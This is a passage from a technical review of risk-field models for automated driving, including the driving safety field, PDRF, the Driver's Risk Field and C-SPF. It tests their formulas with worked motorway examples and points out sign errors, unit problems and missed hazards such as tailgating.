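- Lane marking: SPE = LT·R·R_e·M_e·(1 + DR_e)·(D/2 − r)^(k₂+1) / (k₂ + 1)

The rate at which this energy changes is F·(v_source − v_ego), the product of the force and the relative velocity, which is positive when the gap is closing. (The paper prints this rate more than once, and one version has the sign reversed.) Each source also gets a weight h = min[(D/2y)^k₄, 1], where y is its sideways distance from the centre line of the ego car's lane and k₄ is another constant. The driving safety index is then

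DSI = a × Σ h·SPE + (1 − a) × Σ h·(dSPE/dt)

with a = 0.06 in the road tests.

Those tests also set k₁ = 1, although the model requires k₁ > 1 and the energy formulas divide by k₁ − 1. With k₁ = 1, the force falls as 1/r, so the work needed to bring the ego car in from infinity is infinite. Repeating the tests requires choosing a larger k₁ or measuring the energy from a finite distance. Because the tests gave every driver the same DR of 0.5, they could not show whether the behaviour field adds anything.

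In the motorway scene, the model responds to the lead car's speed in the wrong direction. When the lead car speeds up from 20 to 30 m/s, the Doppler factor behind it falls from 0.69 to 0.60, but its virtual mass grows 2.5 times. The field strength at the ego car therefore more than doubles while the lead car is driving away. Only the rate of change depends on relative speed. That rate turns negative, but whether the whole index falls depends on the constants. With a = 0.06 and k₁ = 1.2, which the paper uses for several plots, the index rises about 2.5 times. With k₁ = 2, the index turns negative. The road tests could not have revealed this problem, because the lead car drove at 25 to 65 km/h, where virtual mass changes by only about 6%.

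The distance r also causes trouble because a metre counts the same in every direction. With k₁ = 1.2, the third car's field strength at the ego car is 22 times the lead car's. The weight h is meant to reduce the influence of cars in other lanes, but with k₄ = 1 and lanes 3.75 m wide it is 0.57, so it cuts the third car's contribution by only 43%.

*REACT* (2025) has a similar problem with speed. Its force is proportional to the source's mass times its speed squared, which is twice the source's kinetic energy relative to the road. A stationary car in the ego car's lane therefore exerts no force, though it is one of the worst hazards on a motorway. The formula also includes a correction for relative speed, which is 4% of a constant β in the motorway scene. Even if the correction changes sign when the lead car starts to pull away, β would have to be nearly 10 for the force to decrease.

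### Acceleration

Neither a Gaussian nor the kinetic field reacts when the lead car's brake lights come on, until its speed has actually changed. Li, Gan and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Driving Risk Potential Field Model Under the Connected and Automated Vehicles*, therefore built the source's acceleration and steering angle into the field. The model first appeared in 2020, and Linheng Li, its lead author, is also an author of Wu and colleagues' paper, which develops the same approach with vehicle size in place of mass. Its formulas are:

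Q = L^s₁ · W^s₂ · e^(αv cos φ)

k′ = √[(x′·e^(w₁v) / (1 + w₂v))² + y′²]

E = λ·Q·e^(βa cos φ) / k′^β₂

Q is the "virtual energy" of a source with length L, width W and speed v, and a is the source's acceleration. φ is the angle between the source's direction of travel and the line to the point, and x′ and y′ are the distances to the point along and across that direction. The virtual distance k′ stretches the field along the road as v increases. The remaining symbols (s₁, s₂, α, β, β₂, λ, w₁ and w₂) are constants to be fitted to driving data.

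Behind the source, cos φ is −1, so braking raises the field there and lowers it ahead. If β is 0.1 and the lead car brakes at 4 m/s², its field at the ego car immediately rises by 49%, while TTC is still 4 s. Speed and acceleration can also offset each other. *Spatial-temporal risk field-based coupled dynamic-static driving risk assessment and trajectory planning* (2025) plots a long, wedge-shaped field at about 15 m/s, but the field of one example car is almost symmetrical because these two effects cancel.

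Wu and colleagues also get relative speed out of what look like absolute speeds. They multiply the lead car's field by the ego car's virtual energy to get a force, then divide by the ego car's size to get an acceleration. For a car directly behind another, cos φ is −1 for the lead car and +1 for the ego car, so the two speed factors combine into

e^(α(v_ego − v_lead))

which grows with the closing speed. For two cars exactly level, both cosines are zero and the factor is 1, as it should be for the third car.

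But the lead car's speed also appears in k′, where it can have the opposite effect by stretching the field further back. Wu and colleagues hold the lead car's speed fixed when they check that the required braking increases with the speed difference, so their check guarantees the right response when the ego car speeds up, but not when the lead car does. If w₁ is positive, e^(w₁v) also eventually outgrows 1 + w₂v, so the field is longest at v = 1/w₁ − 1/w₂ and shrinks above that speed. Whoever fits the constants should make sure that this speed is faster than any traffic.

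### Mass or size

Wu and colleagues dropped mass because they thought it exaggerated the risk from heavy vehicles. If mass simply multiplies the field, a 40-tonne truck's field is twenty times as strong as a two-tonne car's at the same distance. If the field also falls as 1/r, drivers would have to stay twenty times as far from the truck for the same risk. Mass is also impractical to use, because drivers and roadside cameras can see a vehicle's size but not its weight. Tan and colleagues left mass out for much the same reason.

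Scaling the field by vehicle size can exaggerate risk just as much. In *A Vehicle Size-Based Dynamic Model of Artificial Driving Risk Potential Fields*, Ling, Li and colleagues (2024) multiply the field by the ratio of the vehicle's volume (length × width × height) to that of a compact car measuring 4 × 2 × 1.5 m. The field of a truck measuring 12 × 2.5 × 4 m is therefore multiplied by ten. They cite blind spots, handling and crash severity as reasons, but none of these obviously grows in proportion to volume.

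Some fields still use virtual mass, including the one in *Predictive Risk Analysis and Safe Trajectory Planning for Intelligent and Connected Vehicles* (2025). A heavier vehicle does more damage in a crash, but its mass does little to predict whether a crash will happen. When a field multiplies all its factors together, a high value does not show whether a crash is likely or would be severe. Fields built from collision probability and crash energy keep likelihood and severity separate.

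### Road edges and lane markings

Most models treat a road edge as a wall and a lane marking as a low ridge that a car can cross. Ling and colleagues use an inverse square for the edges of a road of width B,

U_edge = ½A·[1/y² + 1/(y − B)²]

where y is the distance from one edge, and they place a Gaussian ridge on each lane line. On their three-lane road, which is 12 m wide, a car in the centre of an outer lane has an edge risk 4.7 times that of a car in the centre of the middle lane. A steering controller might put up with that. As a score, it is a standing penalty for driving correctly in the outside lane.

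Tan and colleagues use an exponential for the edge, Amp·(e^(|d − t|/k) − 1), where d is the distance to the edge and t is the distance at which danger begins. As printed, the formula is zero at d = t and rises on both sides, so the risk would also increase as a car moved farther away beyond t. The formula needs a rule that sets it to zero when d > t. It also reaches only a finite value at the edge, although the paper describes the risk there as tending to infinity.

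The driving safety field treats a lane marking like a spring, which pushes harder the further the car strays from the centre of its lane. Wu and colleagues use the inverse square of the distance from the car's body, and set the strength of a dashed line to zero while the car is changing lanes. They acknowledge that crossing a line breaks a rule but does not by itself cause a collision. When such a term is added to the same total as the surrounding vehicles, part of the score measures obedience to traffic law. That may be useful in a reward, but it will make the score harder to compare with crashes.

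### Recent variations

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Unified Behavior and Control of Autonomous Driving*, score points along the ego car's planned path with a sum of two Gaussians:

ρ = w₁·exp(−½[(Δx/X_s)² + (Δy/Y_s)²]) + w₂·exp(−½[(s_xΔx/X_s)² + (s_yΔy/Y_s)²])

X_s and Y_s are minimum safe distances along and across the road, and the weights add up to 1, with w₁ at least 0.5. The switches s_x and s_y are 1 if the relative acceleration in that direction is negative and 0 otherwise. They are presumably meant to add risk when acceleration makes the situation more dangerous. As printed, though, the second term is largest when both switches are 0, because e⁰ = 1. If w₁ is 0.7, the second term adds 0.3 for a car 150 m away at a steady speed, and turning a switch on can only reduce the total. An implementer would probably want a switch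 that turns the whole second term on or off. The formula also doesn't account for speed, unless the safe distances depend on it.

For curved roads, Li, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Field Effect Planner for Safe Interactive Autonomous Driving on Curved Roads*, make the repulsion from the car in front depend on angle:

U = γ · Δθ / (θ_front − θ_ego) · exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Δθ is a safety threshold, θ_front and θ_ego are the angles of the two cars, and d is the distance between them. The simulated road is a circular arc with radii of 64 m and 70 m, so the difference in angle works as a measure of the gap, with 10° equal to about 12 m. On a straight road both cars have the same heading, so the denominator is zero and the repulsion is infinite at any distance. If the ego car's angle is larger, the repulsion turns into attraction. The strength γ and the width σ can both increase with the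 speeds of the two cars, but neither depends on the difference between those speeds. A front car that accelerates away therefore repels the ego car more strongly.

Hang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Driving Conflict Resolution of Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, curve the field along a turning car's predicted path. They use the car's wheelbase and steering angle to calculate the circle it will follow, and lay a Gaussian ridge along that circle. With a wheelbase of 2.8 m and the front wheels turned by 5°, the circle has a radius of 32 m. The ridge gets wider with the length of the predicted path and with the steering angle, to allow for growing uncertainty. An ellipse would put most of the risk straight ahead of a turning car, where it will not go. At a steering angle of zero the radius is infinite, so a program needs a separate formula for driving straight.

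Raising the lead car's speed from 20 to 30 m/s in the motorway scene is a quick check on a new formula. A result above 1 in the table below means the field at the ego car gets stronger as the lead car begins to pull away.

| Field | Speed it depends on | Value at 30 m/s divided by value at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Gaussian | None | 1 |
| Gaussian with σx = 20 m × e^(c/10) | Closing speed | 0.17 |
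| Tan and colleagues | Relative speed | 0.20 |
| Wang, Wu and colleagues, field strength | The source's own | 2.2 |
| *REACT*, force with β = 1 | Mostly the source's own | 2.1 |
| Wu and colleagues | Both cars' | Depends on the fitted constants |
| Jin and colleagues, fixed safe distances | None | 1 |
| Li, Tian and colleagues | Each car's own | Undefined on a straight road, above 1 on a bend |

### Shapes borrowed from physics

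Designers have taken these shapes from electric charges, springs, sound waves and nuclear forces. *Quantification Method of Driving Risks for Networked Autonomous Vehicles* uses the Morse potential, which describes how two atoms in a molecule attract and repel each other. Physicists can check such a formula against measurements, but Wang, Wang and colleagues point out that driving potentials have no comparable proof and experts design them by hand from their understanding of how people drive.

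Designers often justify a field's shape with reasons that have little to do with crashes. Ling and colleagues, for instance, considered adding a wedge-shaped region behind each car but chose a rounded one because the wedge's sharp corner would make the field too abrupt for followers who may want to change lanes. That reason is sensible if the field will be used to steer a car, but it has no bearing on how likely a collision is in the region behind each car.

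The output also has no natural unit. A score of 0.47 is not a probability, a time or an amount of energy, and doubling A would double every score without changing anything on the road. Wu and colleagues add that the threshold has to change with the kind of situation, so a system would first have to recognise which situation it is in. *Reachable Sets-based Trajectory Planning Combining Reinforcement Learning and iLQR* (2025) lists further limits of risk fields, including little attention to pedestrians and cyclists, factors that are hard to quantify, and the need to calibrate parameters on a lot of real driving data.

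Defenders of hand-designed fields argue that they are easy to inspect. Wang, Wang and colleagues say Gaussians are popular because they are explainable and differentiable, whereas neural networks usually lack explainability. Explainability made it possible to find the faults described in this section with a pocket calculator, which would not have worked on a neural network. Differentiability helps a planner find the safest path quickly, but neither property makes the field's values correct.

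Wang, Wu and colleagues deal with the missing unit by dividing their index by its value in a reference situation, in which the ego car follows a similar car with a headway of 1 s and a TTC of 4 s. At 25 m/s, the ego car would be 25 m behind a car driving at 18.75 m/s. A relative index of 1 then has a clear meaning, but that meaning depends on headway and TTC, the two measures that the field was supposed to improve on. It is still unclear what an index of 2 means, since nothing shows that the danger is twice as great.

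Wu and colleagues convert the field into an acceleration, which has a unit and can be compared with the available braking, much like DRAC. They fitted the constants to 3,063 recorded pairs of cars following each other in Nanjing, so the result is an estimate of how drivers in that traffic respond to the car ahead. It will reproduce their habits, including following too closely if they did so.

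## Fields built from collision probability and crash energy

The Probabilistic Driving Risk Field (PDRF), which Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues published in 2020, has a natural unit. It multiplies the probability of a collision by the energy the ego car would absorb in it, so the result is in joules. For one surrounding vehicle, the formula is

R = 0.5 · M · β² · |Δv|² · p

where M is the ego car's mass, β is the other vehicle's share of the two vehicles' combined mass, Δv is their relative velocity, and p is the probability that they will overlap at one chosen moment in the future.

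### From accelerations to a probability

The model holds the ego car's velocity constant and treats the other car's acceleration as random. That acceleration has two parts, one along the road and one across it, and each follows its own normal distribution, usually centred on zero. Typical spreads (standard deviations) are 0.7 m/s² along the road and 0.2 m/s² across it. The calculation then goes as follows:

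1. Choose a prediction time τ, such as 3 s.
2. Move the ego car forward by τ at its present velocity.
3. Work out the area that the other car could reach by then, given its limits on acceleration and braking and a heading within about 10° of the road's direction.
4. Find the part of that area where the two cars would overlap.
5. Convert the positions in that part into accelerations. A car that starts at x₀ with speed v is at x after time τ if its acceleration is (x − x₀ − vτ) / ½τ².
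6. Integrate the probability of those accelerations. The result is p.

In the motorway scene, the gap to the lead car would shrink from 20 m to 5 m in 3 s if both cars held their speed. An acceleration of a moves the lead car a further 4.5a metres in that time, so the cars overlap if it brakes harder than 5 / 4.5 = 1.11 m/s². An acceleration of −1.11 m/s² is 1.59 standard deviations below zero, so the probability of overlap is 0.056 if the cars are certain to overlap sideways. With the typical sideways spread, it would be 0.054.

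Because the probability changes gradually with position and speed, the PDRF avoids the sudden jumps of two-dimensional TTC.

### From relative speed to joules

The model assumes that the two cars stay together after they collide. Some of their kinetic energy then goes into deforming them, and the lighter car absorbs the larger share. Working this out gives the β² in the formula. The product β|Δv| is the ego car's change of speed in the crash, which crash researchers call delta-v.

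If both cars weigh 1,500 kg, β is 0.5 and the ego car's delta-v is 2.5 m/s. The ego car would absorb 4,690 J, so the risk is 0.056 × 4,690, or about 260 J. For scale, *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* (2023) puts the highest PDRF values in stable motorway driving at about 30,000 J.

A result in joules depends heavily on the assumed spread of accelerations. Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues used a lengthwise spread of 0.4 m/s² to simulate cut-ins and 2 m/s² to simulate hard braking. In the motorway scene, the first setting gives 13 J and the second about 1,070 J. They recommend calibrating the spread on real data for each kind of driving situation. Lu and colleagues compared the PDRF with five other measures. They had to calibrate its internal parameters as well as its warning threshold, and it took the longest of the six to compute.

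The normal distribution also assigns almost no probability to emergency braking. With a spread of 0.7 m/s², the chance that the leader brakes at 5 m/s² or more is less than one in a trillion. But the simulated leaders braked at 5 m/s² in the hard-braking tests, which is presumably why those tests needed the wider spread.

### Road edges

Barriers and other fixed objects beside the road have a separate term:

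R_b = 0.5 · k · M · V_b² · e^(−r/D)

Here k is the rigidity of the object, from 0 for one that absorbs the impact to 1 for one that cannot move. V_b is the ego car's speed towards the object, and r is the distance from the car's centre of gravity to the object. D is a seventh of the distance from the object to the lane centre. The exponential is a proxy for the collision probability. It falls from 1 at the object to about 0.001 at the lane centre, beyond which the term is zero.

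Unlike p, this exponential is chosen by hand rather than derived from a prediction of motion, and it is too low when the car touches an obstacle. Suppose a concrete barrier stands at the edge of a lane 3.75 m wide, and the ego car drifts towards it at 1 m/s. With k = 0.61, the value the 2020 paper uses for a concrete wall, the crash energy is 460 J. A car 1.8 m wide touches the barrier when its centre is 0.9 m away, but at that distance the formula gives a collision probability of only 3.5% and a risk of 16 J. Measuring r from the car's side would correct this.

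The direction of V_b also needs to be checked. The formula squares V_b, so a car steering away from the barrier gets the same score as one drifting towards it at the same distance and speed.

Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues suggest that a path planner could treat lane markings as virtual objects, with k set to match how risky crossing them feels. The total, in joules, would then include some energy that could not be released in a crash.

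### Tailgating and fast approaches

The PDRF can miss serious danger in two situations. The table shows the formula's results for the lead car, for the tailgating pair from the section on established measures, and for a car 10 m behind another and closing on it at 15 m/s. All the cars are 4.5 m long and weigh 1,500 kg, the lengthwise spread is 0.7 m/s², and sideways overlap is certain.

| Prediction time | Ego car behind lead car | Two cars at 30 m/s, 5 m apart | 10 m gap closing at 15 m/s |
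|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | p = 0, 0 J | p = 0, 0 J | p = 1, 42,000 J |
| 2 s | p = 0, 0 J | p = 0.0002, 0 J | p = 0, 0 J |
| 3 s | p = 0.056, 260 J | p = 0.056, 0 J | p = 0, 0 J |
| 4 s | p = 0.45, 2,100 J | p = 0.18, 0 J | p = 0, 0 J |

At 3 s, the tailgating pair has the same collision probability as the ego car and the lead car, because both gaps would be 5 m if nobody braked. But the tailgating cars have no relative speed, so their crash energy and risk are zero, and TTC misses the danger too. The third car in the motorway scene also gets a risk of zero, although the typical spreads give it a 4% chance of overlapping the ego car after 3 s.

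This happens because the probability covers cases where the leader brakes, while the energy uses the relative speed before it has braked. If the leader in the tailgating pair brakes at 1.11 m/s², the cars touch after 3 s at a closing speed of 3.3 m/s. Averaging the energy at impact over all the accelerations that p includes would give the tailgating pair a risk of about 150 J and raise the lead car's risk from 260 J to about 860 J. This correction uses the same data but multiplies energy by probability for each acceleration before integrating.

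*Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* deals with equal speeds differently. Its cost for a pair of vehicles is

C = w_b·C_base + w_a·ln(1 + ½M·v_other²) + w_r·ln(1 + ¼M·|Δv|²)

where the w terms are weights. The first two terms remain when the relative speed is zero, so tailgating gets a score. The disadvantage is that the result is no longer an energy, and the logarithm flattens severity. If the closing speed doubles from 5 to 10 m/s, the crash energy quadruples but the last logarithm rises only from 9.1 to 10.5. The middle term also grows when the leader speeds up and pulls away, which was a fault of the driving safety field too.

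The model assigns almost no risk to the car closing at 15 m/s, even though its TTC is 0.67 s. A 3 s prediction moves it straight through the car ahead and places it 26 m beyond, so the cars would overlap at that moment only if the leader accelerated at 5.8 m/s² or more. The model would detect the crash only with a prediction time between about 0.67 and 1.27 s. A 3 s prediction for the lead car also misses crashes in which it brakes harder than 3.1 m/s², because the ego car would then end up past it. With a spread of 2 m/s², the leader has a 6% chance of braking that hard.

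Checking several prediction times solves this problem and can also suggest whether braking alone is enough to avoid a crash. In one recorded near-crash, Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues found similar risk peaks for prediction times of 3 s and 2 s, which suggested that braking alone was not enough, and the driver did swerve. In another, the 2 s peak was much lower than the 3 s peak, and braking was sufficient.

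A multi-step version for planning predicts 4 s ahead in steps of 1 s. At each step, the other car takes one of 25 combinations of lengthwise and sideways acceleration, which makes 25⁴ = 390,625 possible trajectories. The program removes trajectories that a car could not drive, then calculates the probability of each remaining trajectory by multiplying the probabilities of its accelerations. It then adds up the probabilities of the trajectories that bring the two cars within a set distance, counting each trajectory only at its first collision.

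A step of 1 s can still be too long. If the gap is 16 m and closes at 15 m/s, the cars touch at 1.07 s and would have passed through each other by 1.67 s, so checking for overlap only at 1 s and 2 s will probably miss the crash. Two cars 4.5 m long overlap for 9 m of relative movement, so the interval between checks should be shorter than 9 m divided by the closing speed, or 0.6 s here. Halving the time step in the tree would produce about 150 billion trajectories. Keeping the tree and checking each trajectory more often takes much less computation.

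The multi-step version does not help with tailgating, because it calculates the energy from the expected conditions at each step. If the expected acceleration is zero, the expected relative speed stays at zero however many steps there are.

The single-step version assumes that the other car holds one acceleration for the full 3 s, while the multi-step version draws a new one every second, independently of the last. Random braking and accelerating partly cancel in the multi-step version, so with the same spread of 0.7 m/s², the lead car's collision probability at 3 s falls from 0.056 to a little under 0.01. Neither assumption is realistic. Drivers do change their acceleration, but a driver who is braking now will probably still be braking a second later.

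### How much harm, and to whom

The 2020 model keeps severity separate from probability but only approximates severity. It ignores seat belts, the stiffness of the car at the point of impact, and any rebound. It also assumes that the ego car does not react, so the 260 J is the risk if the ego driver does nothing for 3 s. Braking immediately at 0.625 m/s² would avoid hitting a lead car that holds its speed.

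Energy is also not proportional to injury. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) instead uses S-shaped curves to convert delta-v into the probability of an injury of a given severity. For a 1,500 kg car, a 10% chance of a 2 m/s delta-v and a 1% chance of a 6.3 m/s delta-v both score 300 J, but an injury curve could rank them very differently. The PDRF formula already contains delta-v, so replacing its energy term with an injury probability would be simple, and the result would be easier to interpret than joules.

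A more serious objection is that the formula counts only the energy the ego car absorbs. If a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s, the formula gives the car 170 J. A collision that is sure to happen with a pedestrian would therefore score lower than a 5.6% chance of a mild rear-end crash with the lead car. Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues leave pedestrians and cyclists to future research because the uncertainty about their behaviour differs significantly from the uncertainty about vehicles. Adding them will also require changing the severity term.

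*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) calculates a separate delta-v and injury risk for each vehicle and combines them into the chance that the crash injures at least one person. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of including other road users' risk in 683 simulated scenarios. Compared with a planner that minimised only the automated vehicle's own risk, one that also included other road users' risk reduced their risk by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the automated vehicle's by 7.5% to 8.7%. These are changes in the risk estimated by the planner, not in crashes, and the other road users in the simulations did not react to the automated vehicle.

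Crash severity also depends on which part of the car is hit. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) covers each vehicle with overlapping circles for the front, middle and rear, and gives every pair of circles its own severity, with the largest weight for a front hitting a side. The method integrates over the other vehicle's uncertain position, heading and speed. One estimate with three circles per vehicle takes 0.43 ms on a laptop, which is fast enough for live use.

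For rear-end crashes, though, its example severity formula uses the difference between the squared speeds, v_ego² − v_lead², when it should use the square of the difference, (v_ego − v_lead)². In the motorway scene, this gives a 5 m/s impact a severity of 225 instead of 25, nine times too high. Both formulas give zero at equal speeds. Users can replace the severity formula without changing the rest of the method.

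### Learned prediction in place of the normal distribution

A normal distribution centred on the present speed cannot represent a driver who will probably either stay in lane or change lanes, rather than do something in between. A neural network trained on recorded traffic can output several possible paths with a probability for each. According to *STRAP* (Ning, Bian and colleagues, 2025), Wang and others brought such predictions into the PDRF in 2022, in a version for multi-lane motorways that accounts for lane-change intentions.

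In *EDRF*, Jiang, Han and colleagues (2024) built a new field from the paths predicted by a network called QCNet. They lay a ridge along each path, with a Gaussian cross-section that gets lower and wider with distance. They weight each ridge by the probability of its path, add the ridges together, and multiply the sum by the virtual mass from the driving safety field. To score a pair of vehicles, they multiply the two fields at each position and take the highest product.

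This predicts where a car will go more accurately, but it loses many of the PDRF's improvements. Virtual mass depends on absolute speed and is not measured in joules. The height of the ridge is supposed to represent a probability, but with the published constants it starts above 1 whenever the predicted path is longer than 100 m. A car at 20 m/s covers that distance in 5 s.

The field also shows where each car may be but not when, so two cars that use the same piece of road several seconds apart can appear to be in conflict. Both tailgating and following at a safe distance get a score. With the published constants for the ego car and its 6 s prediction, increasing the gap between two cars at 30 m/s from 5 m to 60 m lowers the score by only about a third.

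*MC-Risk* (Link, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends the same design. It makes the ridge wider at higher speeds, averages the virtual mass over the predicted path, and adds separate fields for pedestrians and road layout. Link, Hu and colleagues tested it on simulated collisions from the RiskBench benchmark, where the task is to identify the road user that poses the danger. The main score, F1, combines missed dangers and false alarms.

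| Method | F1 score |
|---|---|
| *MC-Risk* | 68.6% |
| Everything within a fixed distance | 65.7% |
| *MC-Risk* without the speed-dependent width | 65.1% |
| Kalman filter (simple motion prediction) and overlap check | 59.0% |
| QCNet and overlap check | 51.8% |

The full model also identified the danger earliest, but its lead over a fixed distance is small, and the learned predictor did worse than a Kalman filter when each was paired with a plain overlap check. The benchmark did not include TTC as a baseline. Link and colleagues used only scenarios that end in a collision, so the scores are weak evidence about false alarms in ordinary traffic. None of the scores compares the field's values with how often crashes occur, although they describe the field as calibrated. They have not yet reported tests in which the field controls a car.

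Other recent work keeps both the probability and the timing. *Probability-Based Collision Risk Evaluation of Trajectories for Optimal Control Problems* (2026) gives each moving obstacle a distribution of possible positions that changes over time, and converts these distributions into a smooth risk function for a path planner. *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes* (2025) estimates the chance of a collision over a whole prediction period and can use the output of any suitable predictor. The paper checks its estimates against 2,000 sampled trajectories, each tested for collision at 128 moments over 6 s. These moments are close enough together that no real pair of cars could pass through each other between checks.

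Adding up the overlap probabilities from many moments would count one crash many times. *Risk-Based Filtering of Valuable Driving Situations in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (2025) uses a survival function, the probability that no crash has happened yet, to weight each moment. An implementer could combine this weighting with a learned predictor and calculate the crash energy from the speeds on each predicted path. Tailgating would then score above zero, as long as some predicted paths have the lead vehicle braking.

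## Fields shaped by what drivers perceive

An automated car can have a very low chance of crashing and still frighten the people in it. A passenger who feels unsafe may take over the controls or stop using the system. In the motorway scene, the PDRF gives the third car a risk of zero joules, but many passengers would be uneasy with a car 1.5 m away at 90 km/h. Zuo and colleagues add that an automated car should avoid making nearby drivers feel unsafe. Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020), in *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*, cite a study in which drivers watched replays of recorded drives and preferred the style they thought was their own.

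Perceived risk is how dangerous a situation feels to the person in it. The psychologists Näätänen and Summala defined it as the person's estimate of how likely an event is, multiplied by the event's consequence. The engineering definition of risk has the same form but uses the event's probability instead of the person's estimate. In their theory, drivers correct their driving only when perceived risk passes a personal threshold, rather than trying to hold it at a constant level.

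### The Driver's Risk Field

Kolekar and colleagues turned this theory into a formula, the Driver's Risk Field (DRF). Most risk fields put a hill over each surrounding vehicle. The DRF is a ridge that starts at the ego car and runs along its predicted path, and its height represents how strongly the driver believes that the car may end up at each point. The uncertainty is therefore about the ego car's motion, and not about the other car's as in the PDRF. The calculation has four steps:

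1. Predict the path, assuming that the steering angle δ stays the same. The path is a circle with a radius of the wheelbase divided by tan δ, or a straight line if δ is zero.
2. Calculate the height of the ridge at each point, from the distance s along the path and the distance r to the side of it.
3. Give each point a cost that depends on what is there.
4. Multiply height by cost at every point of a grid and add up the results.

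The height of the ridge is

z = a · exp(−r² / 2σ²), with a = p(s − v·t_la)² and σ = (m + k|δ|)·s + c

where v is the ego car's speed.

| Symbol | What it does | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Sets how steeply the height falls along the path | 0.0064 |
| t_la | Look-ahead time, which sets the length of the ridge | 3.5 s |
| c | Width at the car, a quarter of the car's own width | 0.5 m |
| m | Widening with distance on a straight road | 0.001 |
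| k | Extra widening as the driver steers, with separate values for the inside and outside of the bend | 0 inside, 1.38 outside |

At 25 m/s the ridge is 87.5 m long. Its height is 49 at the ego car and 29 at the lead car's rear bumper, so it is not a probability. In the printed formula, a rises again beyond the look-ahead distance, so a program has to set it to zero there. On a straight road the ridge hardly widens, with σ growing from 0.5 m to 0.59 m. In a bend it widens only on the outside, which makes the simulated driver cut corners as people do.

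The cost is zero on the road, 500 outside the lane and 2,500 for another car. Kolekar and colleagues found most of these values by fitting the model to the driving of one 25-year-old man, who drove ten laps of a simulator track at his normal pace and ten at a faster one. To reproduce the faster laps, they changed only the model's settings for his desired speed, acceleration and risk threshold, which rose from 3,000 to 5,200. These thresholds apply only to the grid they were fitted on, because the score is a sum over grid points. Halving the spacing between the points would roughly quadruple the score.

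In the motorway scene, the third car contributes less than a millionth as much to the DRF's risk estimate as the lead car, because its near side is 2.4 m from the ego car's centre line, or nearly five times σ. A tailgater contributes nothing because the ridge extends only forwards. Kolekar and colleagues suggest later extending the field to all four sides, but have not investigated what shape it would have.

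The score at any moment doesn't depend on the lead car's speed either, since the cost of hitting that car is always 2,500. It does depend strongly on the ego car's speed. Slowing from 25 to 20 m/s with the same gap cuts the lead car's contribution by 46%. In this respect the DRF is more like time headway than TTC. The simulated driver still brakes harder when approaching faster, because the car ahead moves into the ridge more quickly.

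That simulated driver speeds up towards the desired speed as long as the score is below the threshold. When the score exceeds the threshold, the program searches for a steering angle that lowers it enough, and slows the car if steering is not enough. Oddly, the car does not return properly to its own lane after overtaking, because the empty overtaking lane has a cost of only 3.5, and it would speed up at a junction, because there is more open road. Kolekar and colleagues propose adding costs for such places by hand.

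*Risk-Aware Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Under Safety-Critical Scenarios* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a modified DRF to help a neural network predict how drivers react in emergencies. The modified field's ridge has the same maximum height at every speed and is zero beyond its reach. The fixed cost is replaced with a weighted sum of a constant, the other vehicle's kinetic energy and a term for relative speed. The relative-speed term takes the lead car's speed into account, but the kinetic energy term grows when the lead car pulls away, a fault shared with the driving safety field.

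### The Composite Safety Potential Field

Zuo and colleagues score closeness and collision separately in their Composite Safety Potential Field (C-SPF). They call the two parts the subjective field and the objective field. The closeness score is

closeness = exp(−|Δx/γx|^βx − |Δy/γy|^βy)

where Δx and Δy are the gaps along and across the road between the nearest points of the two vehicles. If only one of the gaps is above zero, the score is e⁻¹, or 0.37, when that gap equals γ. This is the value that Zuo and colleagues use as a threshold. The exponent β sets how abruptly the score rises around that gap, and a Gaussian has β = 2.

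Sideways, γy is 1.43 m and βy is 5.0 at all speeds. Lengthwise, both values depend on the ego car's speed v in m/s:

γx = 0.00051053v³ − 0.037051v² + 1.0621v + 1.2925

βx = 0.000022214v³ − 0.0014834v² + 0.0096673v + 3.2589

The scores for lane markings and road edges have the same form and depend on distance from the ego car's centre. The fitted γ is 1.18 m for lane markings and 1.64 m for road edges. The paper concludes that drivers keep further from lane markings than from road edges, but these values imply that they keep further from road edges.

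The collision score assumes that both vehicles hold their velocity. If D is the other vehicle's position relative to the ego car and V is its relative velocity, the two are closest after a time

t_min = −(D·V) / |V|²

and their distance at that time is

d_min = |Dy·Vx − Dx·Vy| / |V|

The score combines the two:

collision = exp[−(d_min/d\*)¹⁰] × exp[−(t_min/7.5 s)²]

Here d\* is half the sum of the two vehicles' widths, which is 1.8 m in the motorway scene. The first factor is close to 1 if the vehicles will pass well within that distance of each other, and drops steeply otherwise. The second factor rises as the moment of passing approaches. If the vehicles are not getting closer, the score is zero.

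For the lead car, γx is 12.7 m and βx is 2.92, so the closeness score is exp(−(20/12.7)^2.92) = 0.02. The ego car is heading straight for it, so d_min is zero, and a time of 4 s gives a collision score of exp(−(4/7.5)²) = 0.75. The third car's closeness score is exp(−(1.5/1.43)⁵) = 0.28, and its collision score is zero because it has no relative speed.

| Situation | Closeness | Collision | TTC |
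|---|---|---|---|
| Lead car | 0.02 | 0.75 | 4 s |
| Third car | 0.28 | 0 | None |
| Two cars at 30 m/s, 5 m apart | 0.94 | 0 | Infinite |

The closeness score therefore responds both to a car alongside and to tailgating at equal speeds, which TTC and the PDRF miss. The third car's score is just below the threshold of 0.37 and would exceed it if the car came 7 cm closer. The score is very sensitive in this range, rising from 0.04 at a sideways gap of 1.8 m to 0.66 at 1.2 m.

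The collision score adds less to TTC. Zuo and colleagues describe it as a collision probability, but it is 0.37 at a TTC of 7.5 s, and far fewer than 37% of drivers at that TTC go on to crash. They chose 7.5 s because about 5% of the TTC values in their motorway data were lower. The score also changes little when the danger is most urgent, rising from 0.85 to 0.96 as TTC falls from 3 s to 1.5 s. It has no term for severity, so a car closing at 20 m/s from 80 m away would also score 0.75.

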